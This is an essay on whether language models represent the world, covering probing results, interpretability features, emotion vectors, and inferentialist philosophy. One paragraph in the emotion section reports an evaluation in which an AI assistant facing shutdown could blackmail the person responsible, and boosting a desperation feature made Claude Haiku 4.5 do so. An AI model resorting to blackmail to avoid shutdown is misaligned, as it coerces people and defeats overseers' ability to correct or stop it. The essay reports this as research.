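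The language models had a real advantage over the word vectors, but most of it came from putting places in the right country. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2-7B's predicted and true latitudes was 0.35, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every probe did worse than predicting the average location. This test is harsher than leaving out one country, and the largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, so the result doesn't rule out a better map in a larger model. But the probes alone show only that Llama-2's activations track something correlated with location, which could be location itself or a set of facts about language and politics from which a probe can infer location.

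### Good predictions, wrong physics

A network that has learned how part of the world works should be able to use that knowledge for more than one task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks can do this. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

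They then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which is easy to calculate for anyone who knows the masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the distance $r$:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The network did badly. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions followed, and they got a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. The same procedure found Newton's law every time for a comparison system that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

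Their general test, an *inductive bias probe*, measures how a network extrapolates from a small amount of new data. For Othello, they gave every board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on a few examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same position, and often different answers for games that lead to different positions. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

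Training on Othello made the network worse at telling positions apart, apparently because it tended to merge positions that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to output the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

This conflicts less than it seems to with the 99.6% accuracy that Nanda and colleagues reported. Their figure is for single squares, and if errors on different squares were independent, the probe would get all 64 right only about 77% of the time. The tests also measure different things. A probe shows whether a simple calculation can extract the board from the activations, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network relies on the board when it learns something new. A network could encode the board without relying on it for a new task, just as someone who knows a city's street map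 can still learn a new bus route stop by stop. The orbit model's result is hard to explain away, though, because one would not expect a network that tracks masses and distances and uses them in a general way to produce five incompatible laws of gravity.

### When several things would fit

In the Othello network, some states vary with both the position of the discs and the set of legal moves, which leaves open which of the two they track. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a problem of this kind for theories of the mind in 1987. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate it with a brain state that normally occurs when someone sees a dog, but that a horse can also cause in poor light. We want to say that the person has mistaken a horse for a dog. But if the state represents whatever causes it, it represents something like "dog, or horse in poor light", and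 there has been no mistake. This is called the *disjunction problem*, after the "or". The plant detector raises the same problem, because its activity on a red maple is an error if it represents green things, but not if it represents plants.

More data about correlations can narrow down the candidates, but it won't solve the problem, because the horse really is one of the state's causes. On the *teleosemantic* theories of Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating or of helping the organism respond to, and its evolutionary or developmental history determines this function. A state with the function of indicating dogs can then misrepresent a horse as a dog, just as a stuck fuel gauge can misrepresent the fuel level.

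This raises a problem for anything without the right history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of a human being. On the classical theories, this "Swampman" has no states that represent anything, although nobody could tell him apart from an ordinary person. A neural network didn't evolve either. But Nicholas Shea has proposed a version of the theory in which function can come from natural selection, from learning from feedback, or from the contribution that a behaviour makes to a system's own survival. In each case, function depends on which outcomes helped to make a disposition persist. Price's frog still snaps at small dark things because those things were usually flies and the flies were food. On Shea's view, Swampman's states would begin to represent things once he had started to learn from his successes and failures.

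Training is a process of this kind, so a state can acquire the function of tracking a condition if training preserved the state partly because it tracked that condition. This fits the Othello results fairly well. Training rewarded the network for predicting legal moves and never directly for representing the board correctly. But two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, and the network's later predictions can draw on its earlier activations, so training put some pressure on the network to distinguish the boards. The states may have the function of tracking the board only as finely as predicting moves requires.

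A language model's task can depend on its stage of training. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news hasn't spread and nobody has retrained the model, so it still answers "Warsaw". The model fails if its task is to name Poland's capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people would write next, because most people would still write "Warsaw". Initial training rewards only predicting the probable next word, so Williams thinks that a model with no other training has the task of predicting text. When developers then train a chatbot on people's rankings of its replies, an answer can be ranked lower because it is false, and he concludes that giving true answers can become part of the model's task.

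Even when a model is trained on people's ratings of its answers, its states could have the function of tracking either the world or what the raters believe. Raters can reward only what seems true to them, and if they share a mistake, training will strengthen it. One could therefore say that the states have the function of tracking raters' beliefs. Following Shea's approach, one could reply that the raters' approval made the model's habits persist partly because the raters were often right. This reply is weaker for topics on which raters are often wrong.

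### Can a text-only model track anything but text?

The frog's visual system is at least connected to flies. A language model trained only on text receives and produces tokens, so perhaps its features track only words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and answers in place of one of the islanders. Its replies may be convincing, but it has never come across a coconut and has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with one.

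Coelho Mollo and Millière reply in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the octopus is connected to coconuts through the islanders. They argue that a state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training selected it because it carries that information. People who live among coconuts write the text, so it carries information about coconuts. Humans depend on such chains too, since nearly everyone who knows about quarks learned of them from other people. For the selection requirement, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later training for accuracy, as Iwan Williams does. They suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in narrow, rule-governed domains such as board games.

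They also think a model doesn't need a body or a camera to track the world, and that having one isn't enough. A model that receives images might track only patterns of pixels unless its training gave its states some further function. Attaching a language model to a robot doesn't change what the model's states are about if another program controls the movements, but newer robot models that learn from the results of their own actions are different.

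Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper, objected that people also choose the internal states of a simple industrial controller because those states guide successful behaviour. This is true, and it would be a serious objection to an account of understanding. But an account of tracking should include simple devices, since a fuel gauge e-represents the fuel. The length of the causal chain is a more worrying problem for their view. As Iwan Williams notes, people often write about things that are absent, fictional or merely possible, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign of a nearby coconut.

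In his own paper, he considers another way a text-only model might connect to the world. A city map represents a city partly because the distances between points on the map match the distances between places. There is a *structural correspondence* if one can pair internal states with external things so that whenever two states $a$ and $b$ stand in a relation $R$, the paired things $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ stand in a relation $S$, which can be quite different from $R$. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, for example, compared several language models' activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional map of how people see colours, and found a modest but statistically significant match. The activations for words such as "turquoise", "violet" and "olive" were similar or different in roughly the way the colours are, although the models had learned only from text.

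Structural correspondences are too common to establish representation on their own. The distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between some asteroids, but the brain would still not represent asteroids. Iwan Williams holds that a correspondence supports representation only if the system *exploits* it. Later processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and the system's success at its task must depend on how well those relations match the external ones. The asteroid correspondence fails the second condition because it makes no difference to whether the frog catches prey.

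The colour result is harder to judge. The way people use colour words also mirrors the similarities between colours, so the model might exploit a correspondence with word use and match the colours only as a side effect. Iwan Williams suggests an experiment that could distinguish these two kinds of correspondence for capital cities. People probably mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, even though Canberra is the capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the pattern in the text or the political facts more closely, and see which change improves its performance more. Performance would mean predicting text for a model with only the initial training, and giving true answers for a chatbot trained to be accurate. Nobody seems to have carried out the full comparison. In 2023 Chen and colleagues pushed two models' activations away from the correct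 coordinates of cities, and the models became worse at naming the country each city was in, but the team did not test whether word statistics could explain the result.

### Do networks converge on one picture of reality?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that the features of language models resemble those of networks trained on photographs, and that the resemblance increases as networks get larger and better. They proposed that different networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality" because the photographs and the text reflect the same reality. If the features of language models tracked only words, there would be no obvious reason for this resemblance.

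Their account of this model uses *pointwise mutual information*, $\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}$, which measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. They propose that a network has a model of the world if the similarities between its activations reproduce these values for the events that produced the data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks trained on different kinds of data have similar activations but rejects this explanation. It objects that representations could not converge to the probabilities of events in the world, because those probabilities are not themselves a representation.

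There is also a statistical problem. To compare a vision network with a language network, researchers need matching inputs, such as photographs and their captions. They can then calculate how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs and compare the two overall patterns. They can also take each photograph's nearest neighbours in the vision network and check how many of their captions are among the nearest neighbours in the language network. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher scores even if their activations have nothing to do with each other. With $n$ inputs and activations of $d_x$ and $d_y$ numbers, one quantity behind many of the overall measures has an expected value of

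$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

for unrelated activations, under simple assumptions, when one might have expected zero. So the score tends to rise with the width of the networks. The neighbour measure has a much smaller problem, because its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours. With ten neighbours and 1,001 inputs, that is only 1%, however wide the networks are.

Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer networks allow 2,304.

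Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs, and repeating the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layer. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Most of the convergence in the overall measures disappeared. Agreement remained on which items were nearest neighbours, but not on how near they were. They propose instead an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which things are close to each other.

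This claim is weaker, but it still describes something that networks trained on pictures and on text have in common, and coincidence alone wouldn't explain it. Landau and Keren argue, however, that no amount of agreement between networks can show what their states represent. A measure of similarity can't distinguish correct states from errors or solve the disjunction problem. Two networks that both grouped green things with plants would agree closely. Landau and Keren recommend instead studying how other parts of each network use its states and how those states contribute to success at particular tasks.

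### The same thing under different descriptions

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives a more positive account of what features do. People can write about the Golden Gate Bridge by name or as San Francisco's most famous landmark, and in hundreds of languages. A model can better predict how these texts continue if it treats them all as being about the same thing. Beckmann and Queloz borrow Millikan's term *same-tracking* for this ability to re-identify a thing under different descriptions.

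The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It is active for photographs of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages. This is evidence of *sensitivity*, but a feature for bridges in general would pass the same test. So the researchers also checked the feature's *specificity* and found that it was most strongly active only when the bridge was present, though it could be weakly active for similar bridges. The plant detector would have done badly on both tests as a detector of green, since it misses emeralds and responds to red maples.

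Same-tracking is much better evidence than the accuracy of a single probe. A French sentence, an English nickname and a photograph share no string of letters, so a feature that responds to all of them isn't tracking one. A sceptic can still object, as Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge, that any system that compresses its data efficiently will contain states that correlate with the data's source, and that these states need not be about anything. They reply that amplifying the feature changes what the model writes, so the feature is more than a passive correlate. They add that training selects features for their effects, which can give them functions.

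They also point out that training teaches a model to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if the distinction improves its predictions, and they compare this with John Dewey's pragmatist view that the test of an idea lies in its consequences. Many distinctions that help predict text are ones that people also make, but some may not be. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the contents of these models' states are partly alien to us. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, labelled "transit infrastructure", is active for trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, and also for wormholes. Perhaps it represents transit infrastructure and is wrongly active for wormholes. Or perhaps it represents ways of getting from one place to another, for which English has no single word, and only the label is wrong.

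## What internal features do inside the network

The two green features in Anthropic's notes would both pass a simple test for tracking green text. They are in similar middle layers, and both are active on the same token when the model reads the question about the colour of grass. But only one of them changes the answer to "Red" when suppressed. The difference must be in what the features cause, which a list of the passages that activate them can't show.

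### Two green features

The *naming feature* affects the answer about grass, and the *colour-code feature* affects the answer about green's hex code.

A feature can change the output directly, by making certain words more likely, or indirectly, by acting on features in later layers. The two features here both directly make "green" words more likely, so their direct effects don't distinguish them. Anthropic's researchers therefore listed the later features that each one affects most, using a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

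The method relies on a *cross-layer transcoder*. A sparse autoencoder learns to copy an activation, whereas a transcoder learns to do the perceptrons' work. From the activation that enters a layer, it predicts what the perceptrons in that layer and later ones will add to the running total. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector for each layer it adds to. If a source feature $s$ adds something in the direction that a later target feature $t$ reads, then $s$ pushes $t$ up. The *virtual weight* measures how strongly:

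$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t.$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is what $s$ adds at layer $\ell$ for each unit of its activation, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$.

Virtual weights can be misleading on their own. Millions of features share a space with far fewer dimensions, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active on the same text. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the entries had no clear relation to games. They corrected for this with a measure called TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution):

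$$\text{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st},$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the two activations and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text. The fraction is roughly how active the source is when the target is active. A weight of 5 between features that are never active together therefore counts for nothing, while a weight of 0.5 counts for 2 if the source averages 4 whenever the target is active.

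On this measure, the two green features have completely different connections. The colour-code feature acts on features that predict the next digits of a hex code or recognise a line of code that sets a colour. The naming feature acts on features for colour names in several languages, including one that directly promotes the word "green".

However, Ameisen and colleagues found that the correction gives high scores to some connections with tiny virtual weights because the two features are so often active together. TWERA therefore partly measures correlation. It also handles inhibition poorly and leaves out effects that travel through attention. The better evidence is that the connections led to a correct prediction. They suggested that the colour-code feature would matter if the model were asked for green's hex value, and it did when the researchers tried this.

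Another of their prompts, "What is the color of a sapphire?", activates three features that at first all seem to concern blue. One seems to be about colours in general, and another about red, green and blue as the colours that computer screens mix. Only the third is consistently about naming the colour blue, and only suppressing that one changes the answer, from "blue" to "red".

In the ranking test on ten groups of similar-looking features, most of the improvement came from the connections to downstream features. If Claude puts the right feature in place $r$ out of $n$ candidates, the score is $(r-1)/(n-1)$, so lower is better. Adding the promoted output words to the activating passages barely helped, lowering the score from 0.457 to 0.446. Adding the downstream features instead lowered it to 0.381, and adding both lowered it to 0.355. In a group of four, a score of 0.457 means the right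 feature is in place 2.4 on average, and 0.355 means place 2.1. Guessing would give 2.5.

So downstream connections help, but most of the difficulty remains. Ten groups is also a small sample, and the researchers ask readers to treat the findings like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The individual suppressions are more convincing than the averages.

### From Dallas to Austin

Suppressing one feature can show that it matters to an answer, but not how the network reaches the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced several successive steps. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall its capital, but a model might have memorised a direct link from "Dallas"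 and "capital" to "Austin".

The researchers used a transcoder with 30 million features to draw an *attribution graph*, which shows how much each active feature contributes to the others on a single prompt. They then grouped similar features by hand. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-promoting features together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut alongside these steps.

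Because a transcoder only approximates the network, the graph was a hypothesis. The researchers tested it by suppressing each group of features in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features reduced the activity of the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features reduced the activity of the capital-promoting features but had little effect on the Texas features. The model's answers also changed in sensible ways. Without the Dallas features it named other state capitals, and without the capital-promoting features it named things that weren't capitals.

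In the most informative test, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features were active for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this. Some later part of the network must use whichever state's features are active to produce that state's capital.

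Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases come from the successes. Some substitutions also needed a stronger intervention, notably those that swapped in features for a place that isn't a US state.

A later Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports a similar test on 50 two-step prompts. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated a direction that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. They used these directions to replace one word with another inside an activation without changing the rest of it. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8". When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the activation, it answered "6". These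 replacements produced the expected answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Replacing "spider" with "ant" takes effect about 17% earlier in the network than replacing "8" with "6", which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number. If the "spider" direction simply contained a bit of "8", both replacements should work at the same depth.

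The same exchange can also work for several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 question templates covering countries, months, animals and number words, the exchange succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a push twice as strong. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. Where it works, a single direction has a much wider role than either green feature, because many later operations use it. These experiments measure only what happens, so they don't settle whether such a role is inferential.

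### Emotion concepts and choices

Facts about capitals are easy to test because each question has one right answer. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied features with more diffuse effects. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, such as "calm" or "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories about it and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The resulting direction is called an *emotion vector*.

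These vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking some Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose, from a safe 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose, so it wasn't tracking the word "terrified" or the good feeling the user described. Sofroniew and colleagues think its activity reflected an assessment of the situation and preparation for a worried reply.

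The researchers found that the emotion vectors generally track whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming text. They also looked for a direction that would track a character's emotion throughout a conversation, even when the conversation was about something else. A probe trained to do this seemed promising, with accuracies between 39% and 83% on five kinds of dialogue where guessing would score about 7%. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

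To test whether the emotion vectors affect the model's behavior, the researchers listed 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to defrauding elderly people, and asked the model to choose between them in pairs. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. An activity's score tended to be higher the more it activated the "blissful" vector ($r = 0.71$) and lower the more it activated the "hostile" vector ($r = -0.74$).

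A correlation could arise without the vectors affecting the choices, so they also steered. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the standard Elo scale, the chance of choosing an activity that is $d$ points ahead of its rival is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

If the model is equally likely to choose either of two activities, steering one with the "blissful" vector would therefore raise its chance of being chosen to about 77%, while steering it with the "hostile" vector instead would lower that chance to about 15%.

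Steering experiments alone don't show that a network uses the vectors this way on its own, but there is some reason to think this one does. Across the 35 vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues steered with, the size of the effect correlated strongly with how well the vector's ordinary activity predicted the model's choices ($r = 0.85$). They call the resulting behaviour "functional emotions" and stress that it doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

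Anthropic's notes on downstream connections describe a case similar to that of the green features, but involving emotion. The researchers tested several features related to desperation in a scenario where an AI assistant is about to be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the features had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for talking about it. Boosting that feature made the model resort to blackmail, but boosting the others did not.

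### Information, use and error

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation inside a network a "representation", and in that sense it is trivial that networks contain them. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, wants a sense that can explain what a model does and that experiments can test. She proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural:

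- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

She regards these as building blocks for a theory and leaves open whether they are strictly necessary or sufficient.

A successful probe on new examples is enough to establish information. To test for use, Harding would remove the information from an activation $h$ and see whether the model does worse. But nobody knows exactly how the rest of the network reads $h$, so she lets a range of plausible probes stand in for it. An intervention $a$ removes information if every such probe $g$ becomes less certain about the property, that is, if

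$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probe's predictions are. Probes for other properties should give much the same predictions as before. Otherwise the model might do worse because the intervention damaged something else.

The model's errors also have to match the information that was removed. Suppose the model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If removing information about grammatical number changes both to 50%, the model was probably using that information. If the result is 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the intervention has changed the tense and left grammatical number intact.

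By this standard, the grass experiment is fairly good evidence of use. Suppressing the naming feature produced "Red", which is wrong but still a colour, so the model evidently kept the information that the question was about a colour. But Anthropic's researchers multiplied the feature's activation by a negative number rather than just removing the feature, which may push the model away from green instead of leaving it uncertain. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas and Texas features in the same way. Strictly, these experiments show only that the features causally influence the answers, which is slightly less than Harding asks for.

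A feature's measured effect also depends on where researchers look for it. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) mentions that some features with a strong effect on a linear probe had no similar effect on the text the model wrote. Altering such a feature changes what a researcher can read from the network, but the network may make little use of the feature.

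As an example of misrepresentation, Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model has mistaken the noun "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, a researcher would alter the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the model becomes more inclined to accept the sentence. If it does, that is evidence that the model had misrepresented the word. The Texas substitution does the reverse, replacing a correct state with an incorrect one. It is good evidence of use, but it doesn't explain any mistake the model makes on its own.

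*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's third condition, that it must be possible for a representation to be wrong. Harding includes it because misrepresentation should explain a system's failures, as representation explains its successes. The paper argues that neither explains anything alone. This seems right, since a model can represent Texas correctly and still name the wrong capital because a later step fails. But the disjunction problem is another reason to keep the condition, because a state that can't be wrong represents whatever activates it.

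### When the network uses a relation

So far the candidates for representation have been single directions, but relations between activations might also represent something. For example, the relations between a model's activations for colour words match the relations between colours as people see them.

In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Fintan Mallory agrees with Iwan Williams that a relation between states represents something only if some operation exploits it. He says a set of states has an *analogue* format when its structure mirrors that of what it represents, and reserves *structural representation* for cases in which the network computes with the relations between the states. An analogue format can be useful even without such computation. For example, if similar states stand for similar colours, a little noise in an activation causes only a small error.

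Attention is an operation of the right kind. For positions $i$ and $j$ in a text, it calculates

$$(W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j),$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the activations and training has set the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The result depends on how the two activations are related, and it determines how much information moves from $j$ to $i$. Older recurrent networks compress everything they have read into one running list of numbers. Mallory points out that they have no operation for comparing the activations of two words, so whatever relations hold between those activations can't represent anything for the network.

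Attention compares the activations only after the two matrices have transformed them, so the relation it uses may not be the distance that a researcher has measured. To show that the colour match is a structural representation, researchers would need to find an operation, such as an attention component, whose result depends on the similarity between activations, then change that similarity and see what happens. Corey Maley argues that the distinction between analogue and structural representation is unnecessary, but even on that view, researchers would still have to find the operation to say what the match does for the model.

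### Tracking with and without a role

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured something close to how often tracking and role occur together, for thousands of features in two versions of Google's Gemma-2. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most promotes. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on that list. The *output score* is how much boosting the feature raises the listed tokens' probability after the neutral opening "In my experience,".

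Most features had either a high input score or a high output score, with the other score near zero. High input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones. A feature for "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it moderately produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

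The "hair" feature is less like a thermometer than like a thermostat setting, which helps to bring about a temperature. The rhyme-planning features that Lindsey and colleagues found work similarly. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" is active at the line break, before the model has written anything about a rabbit. Suppressing it there changes how the next line ends. Such a feature helps to cause the model's upcoming word, and in that sense one could say that it tracks the word.

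A feature can also track something without affecting how the model does the task at hand. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Claude read a passage in Spanish. The direction for "Spanish" was active whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage or spot an inserted French sentence. When the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one, the model named French as the language and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and spotted the French sentence.

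The table classifies each case by whether the feature is active when the text is about what its label names, and whether the feature has the role its label suggests.

| | Has the role in the task | Lacks the role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Tracks what the label names** | Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku: active for Dallas, and replacing them with California features changes "Austin" to "Sacramento" (Lindsey and colleagues) | "Spanish" direction in Claude: active on Spanish text, but exchanging it for "French" doesn't affect how the model continues the text |
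| **Doesn't track it** | "Hair" feature in Gemma-2: other words activate it most, but boosting it produces text about hair (Arad and colleagues) | No established example |

The empty cell is unsurprising because researchers have little reason to label a direction that tracks nothing and has no effect. Many middle-layer features in Gemma-2 scored low on both measures, but the measures depend on particular words. A feature for an abstract idea, or one that works mainly through other features, could score low and still have a large effect.

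The other cells matter for anyone who says that a feature represents a concept and means that it both tracks the concept and plays a role in the network. Because either can occur without the other, each needs its own evidence. A list of passages that activate a feature and a successful steering experiment each support only half of the claim.

Having both properties isn't quite enough either. A feature for "contact" in Gemma-2 had a high input score, 0.87, and a moderate output score, 0.22. But boosting it made the model write "lenses" again and again, as if "contact" had been the previous word. That effect fits the phrase "contact lenses" better than the concept of contact. Later parts of the network also have to use a feature as information about the thing it tracks. Landau and Keren similarly say that a representation's function depends on the subsystems that use it as well as on what causes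 it. The Texas features come closest to meeting this requirement, because a mention of Dallas activates them and a later step uses them to find the capital of the state that Dallas is in.

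## Whether a causal role in a network is an inferential role

When Lindsey and colleagues replaced a model's Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A person who concluded that Sacramento is the capital of Oakland's state because Oakland is in California would be making an inference. In the model, some activations caused others. Whether that is also an inference depends on what inferring involves, and on Robert Brandom's detailed account, causation isn't enough.

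### What a claim commits a speaker to

For Brandom, making a claim is a move in a social practice, like a move in a game that changes the score. Suppose Ann says that the museum is closed on Mondays. She undertakes a *commitment*, so Bob may ask for her reasons and hold her to the consequences. She is committed, for example, to the consequence that they can't visit the museum this Monday, even if she hasn't thought of it. If she read the opening hours on the door this morning, she also has *entitlement* to her claim, and Bob can repeat it on her authority. If she is guessing, she is just as committed but not entitled. Two claims are *incompatible* if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, as with Ann's claim and the claim that the museum is open every day.

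Brandom thinks that these relations fix what a claim means, and he can define one kind of entailment from incompatibility alone. If $I(p)$ is the set of claims incompatible with $p$, then

$$p \text{ entails } q \quad\text{if and only if}\quad I(q) \subseteq I(p).$$

"The tie is scarlet" entails "the tie is red" because everything that rules out its being red, such as its being green, also rules out its being scarlet. The reverse entailment doesn't hold, because "the tie is crimson" rules out its being scarlet but not its being red.

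Speakers keep track of each other's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls *scorekeeping*. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses this idea to explain what is wrong with overclaiming by language models. A sentence that goes beyond the evidence encourages readers to reason from it as if the matter were settled, and the model will never have to answer for the results. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, turns to Brandom for the related reason that a model can refer to the right things and still say false or unstable things about them.

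One can test some of this by comparing a model's answers to different prompts. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a model that asserts something in one answer must not deny it, or anything else the assertion commits it to, in another. But the rule has exceptions, since one answer might be sarcastic, or one might concern Euclidean geometry and the other hyperbolic geometry. Before scoring two answers as inconsistent, someone has to decide whether each was meant sincerely and what it was about.

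### From causes to correctness

One can state the doubt about the Dallas circuit as an argument:

1. Experiments on features show what causes what.
2. An inferential role is a matter of what it is correct to infer.
3. No pattern of causes settles, by itself, what is correct.
4. So finding a circuit is not yet finding an inference.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Suppose the circuit gives the right capital for 49 states but "Las Vegas" for Nevada. We could say its role is to find a state's capital and that it makes a mistake about Nevada. Or we could say its role is to find Nevada's largest city and every other state's capital, in which case it works perfectly. Both descriptions fit everything the circuit does, and further experiments would only give us more behaviour to describe in both ways.

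Saul Kripke made this problem famous in his book on Wittgenstein, with the example of addition. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on it to argue that a machine can produce the right sums without following the rule for addition. Brandom objects similarly to *regularism*, the view that norms are just regularities in what people do. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) quotes him as saying that such views may leave no room for the distinction between "what is done and what is correct".

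An experiment in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) comes fairly close to showing one claim supporting another inside a network. The researchers found directions that separate sentences a model treats as true from those it treats as false. When they moved a premise along such a direction, related hypotheses partly moved with it. But irrelevant context also had a sizeable effect on where a hypothesis ended up. The researchers counted this as an error based on their own expectations of how the probability of a sentence should change, rather than on a standard supplied by the network.

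The argument also applies to brains. Neurons only cause other neurons to fire, so nobody could find an inference by studying neurons alone. Brandom can accept this, because on his view people make inferences by holding each other to standards. The argument therefore doesn't show that networks differ from people.

Training might supply the missing standard. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* points out that developers train chatbots on human feedback and that users steer them with prompts, so their use of language has a public side. If training penalises the answer "Las Vegas" for the capital of Nevada, that is a reason to call it a mistake. This handles the Nevada case fairly well, but Brandom's parrot was also trained and could get "That's red" wrong, and Brandom still denies that it has the concept of red. The standard has to cover inferences from one claim to another.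 Next-word prediction doesn't quite provide this, since it rewards reproducing an author's bad arguments, but human raters can mark down a conclusion that doesn't follow.

One could also reject the second premise. Price's i-representation doesn't require norms, so a feature could i-represent Texas in the way that x7 in the tax software represents the tax-free allowance. This is a legitimate claim, but it isn't about inference.

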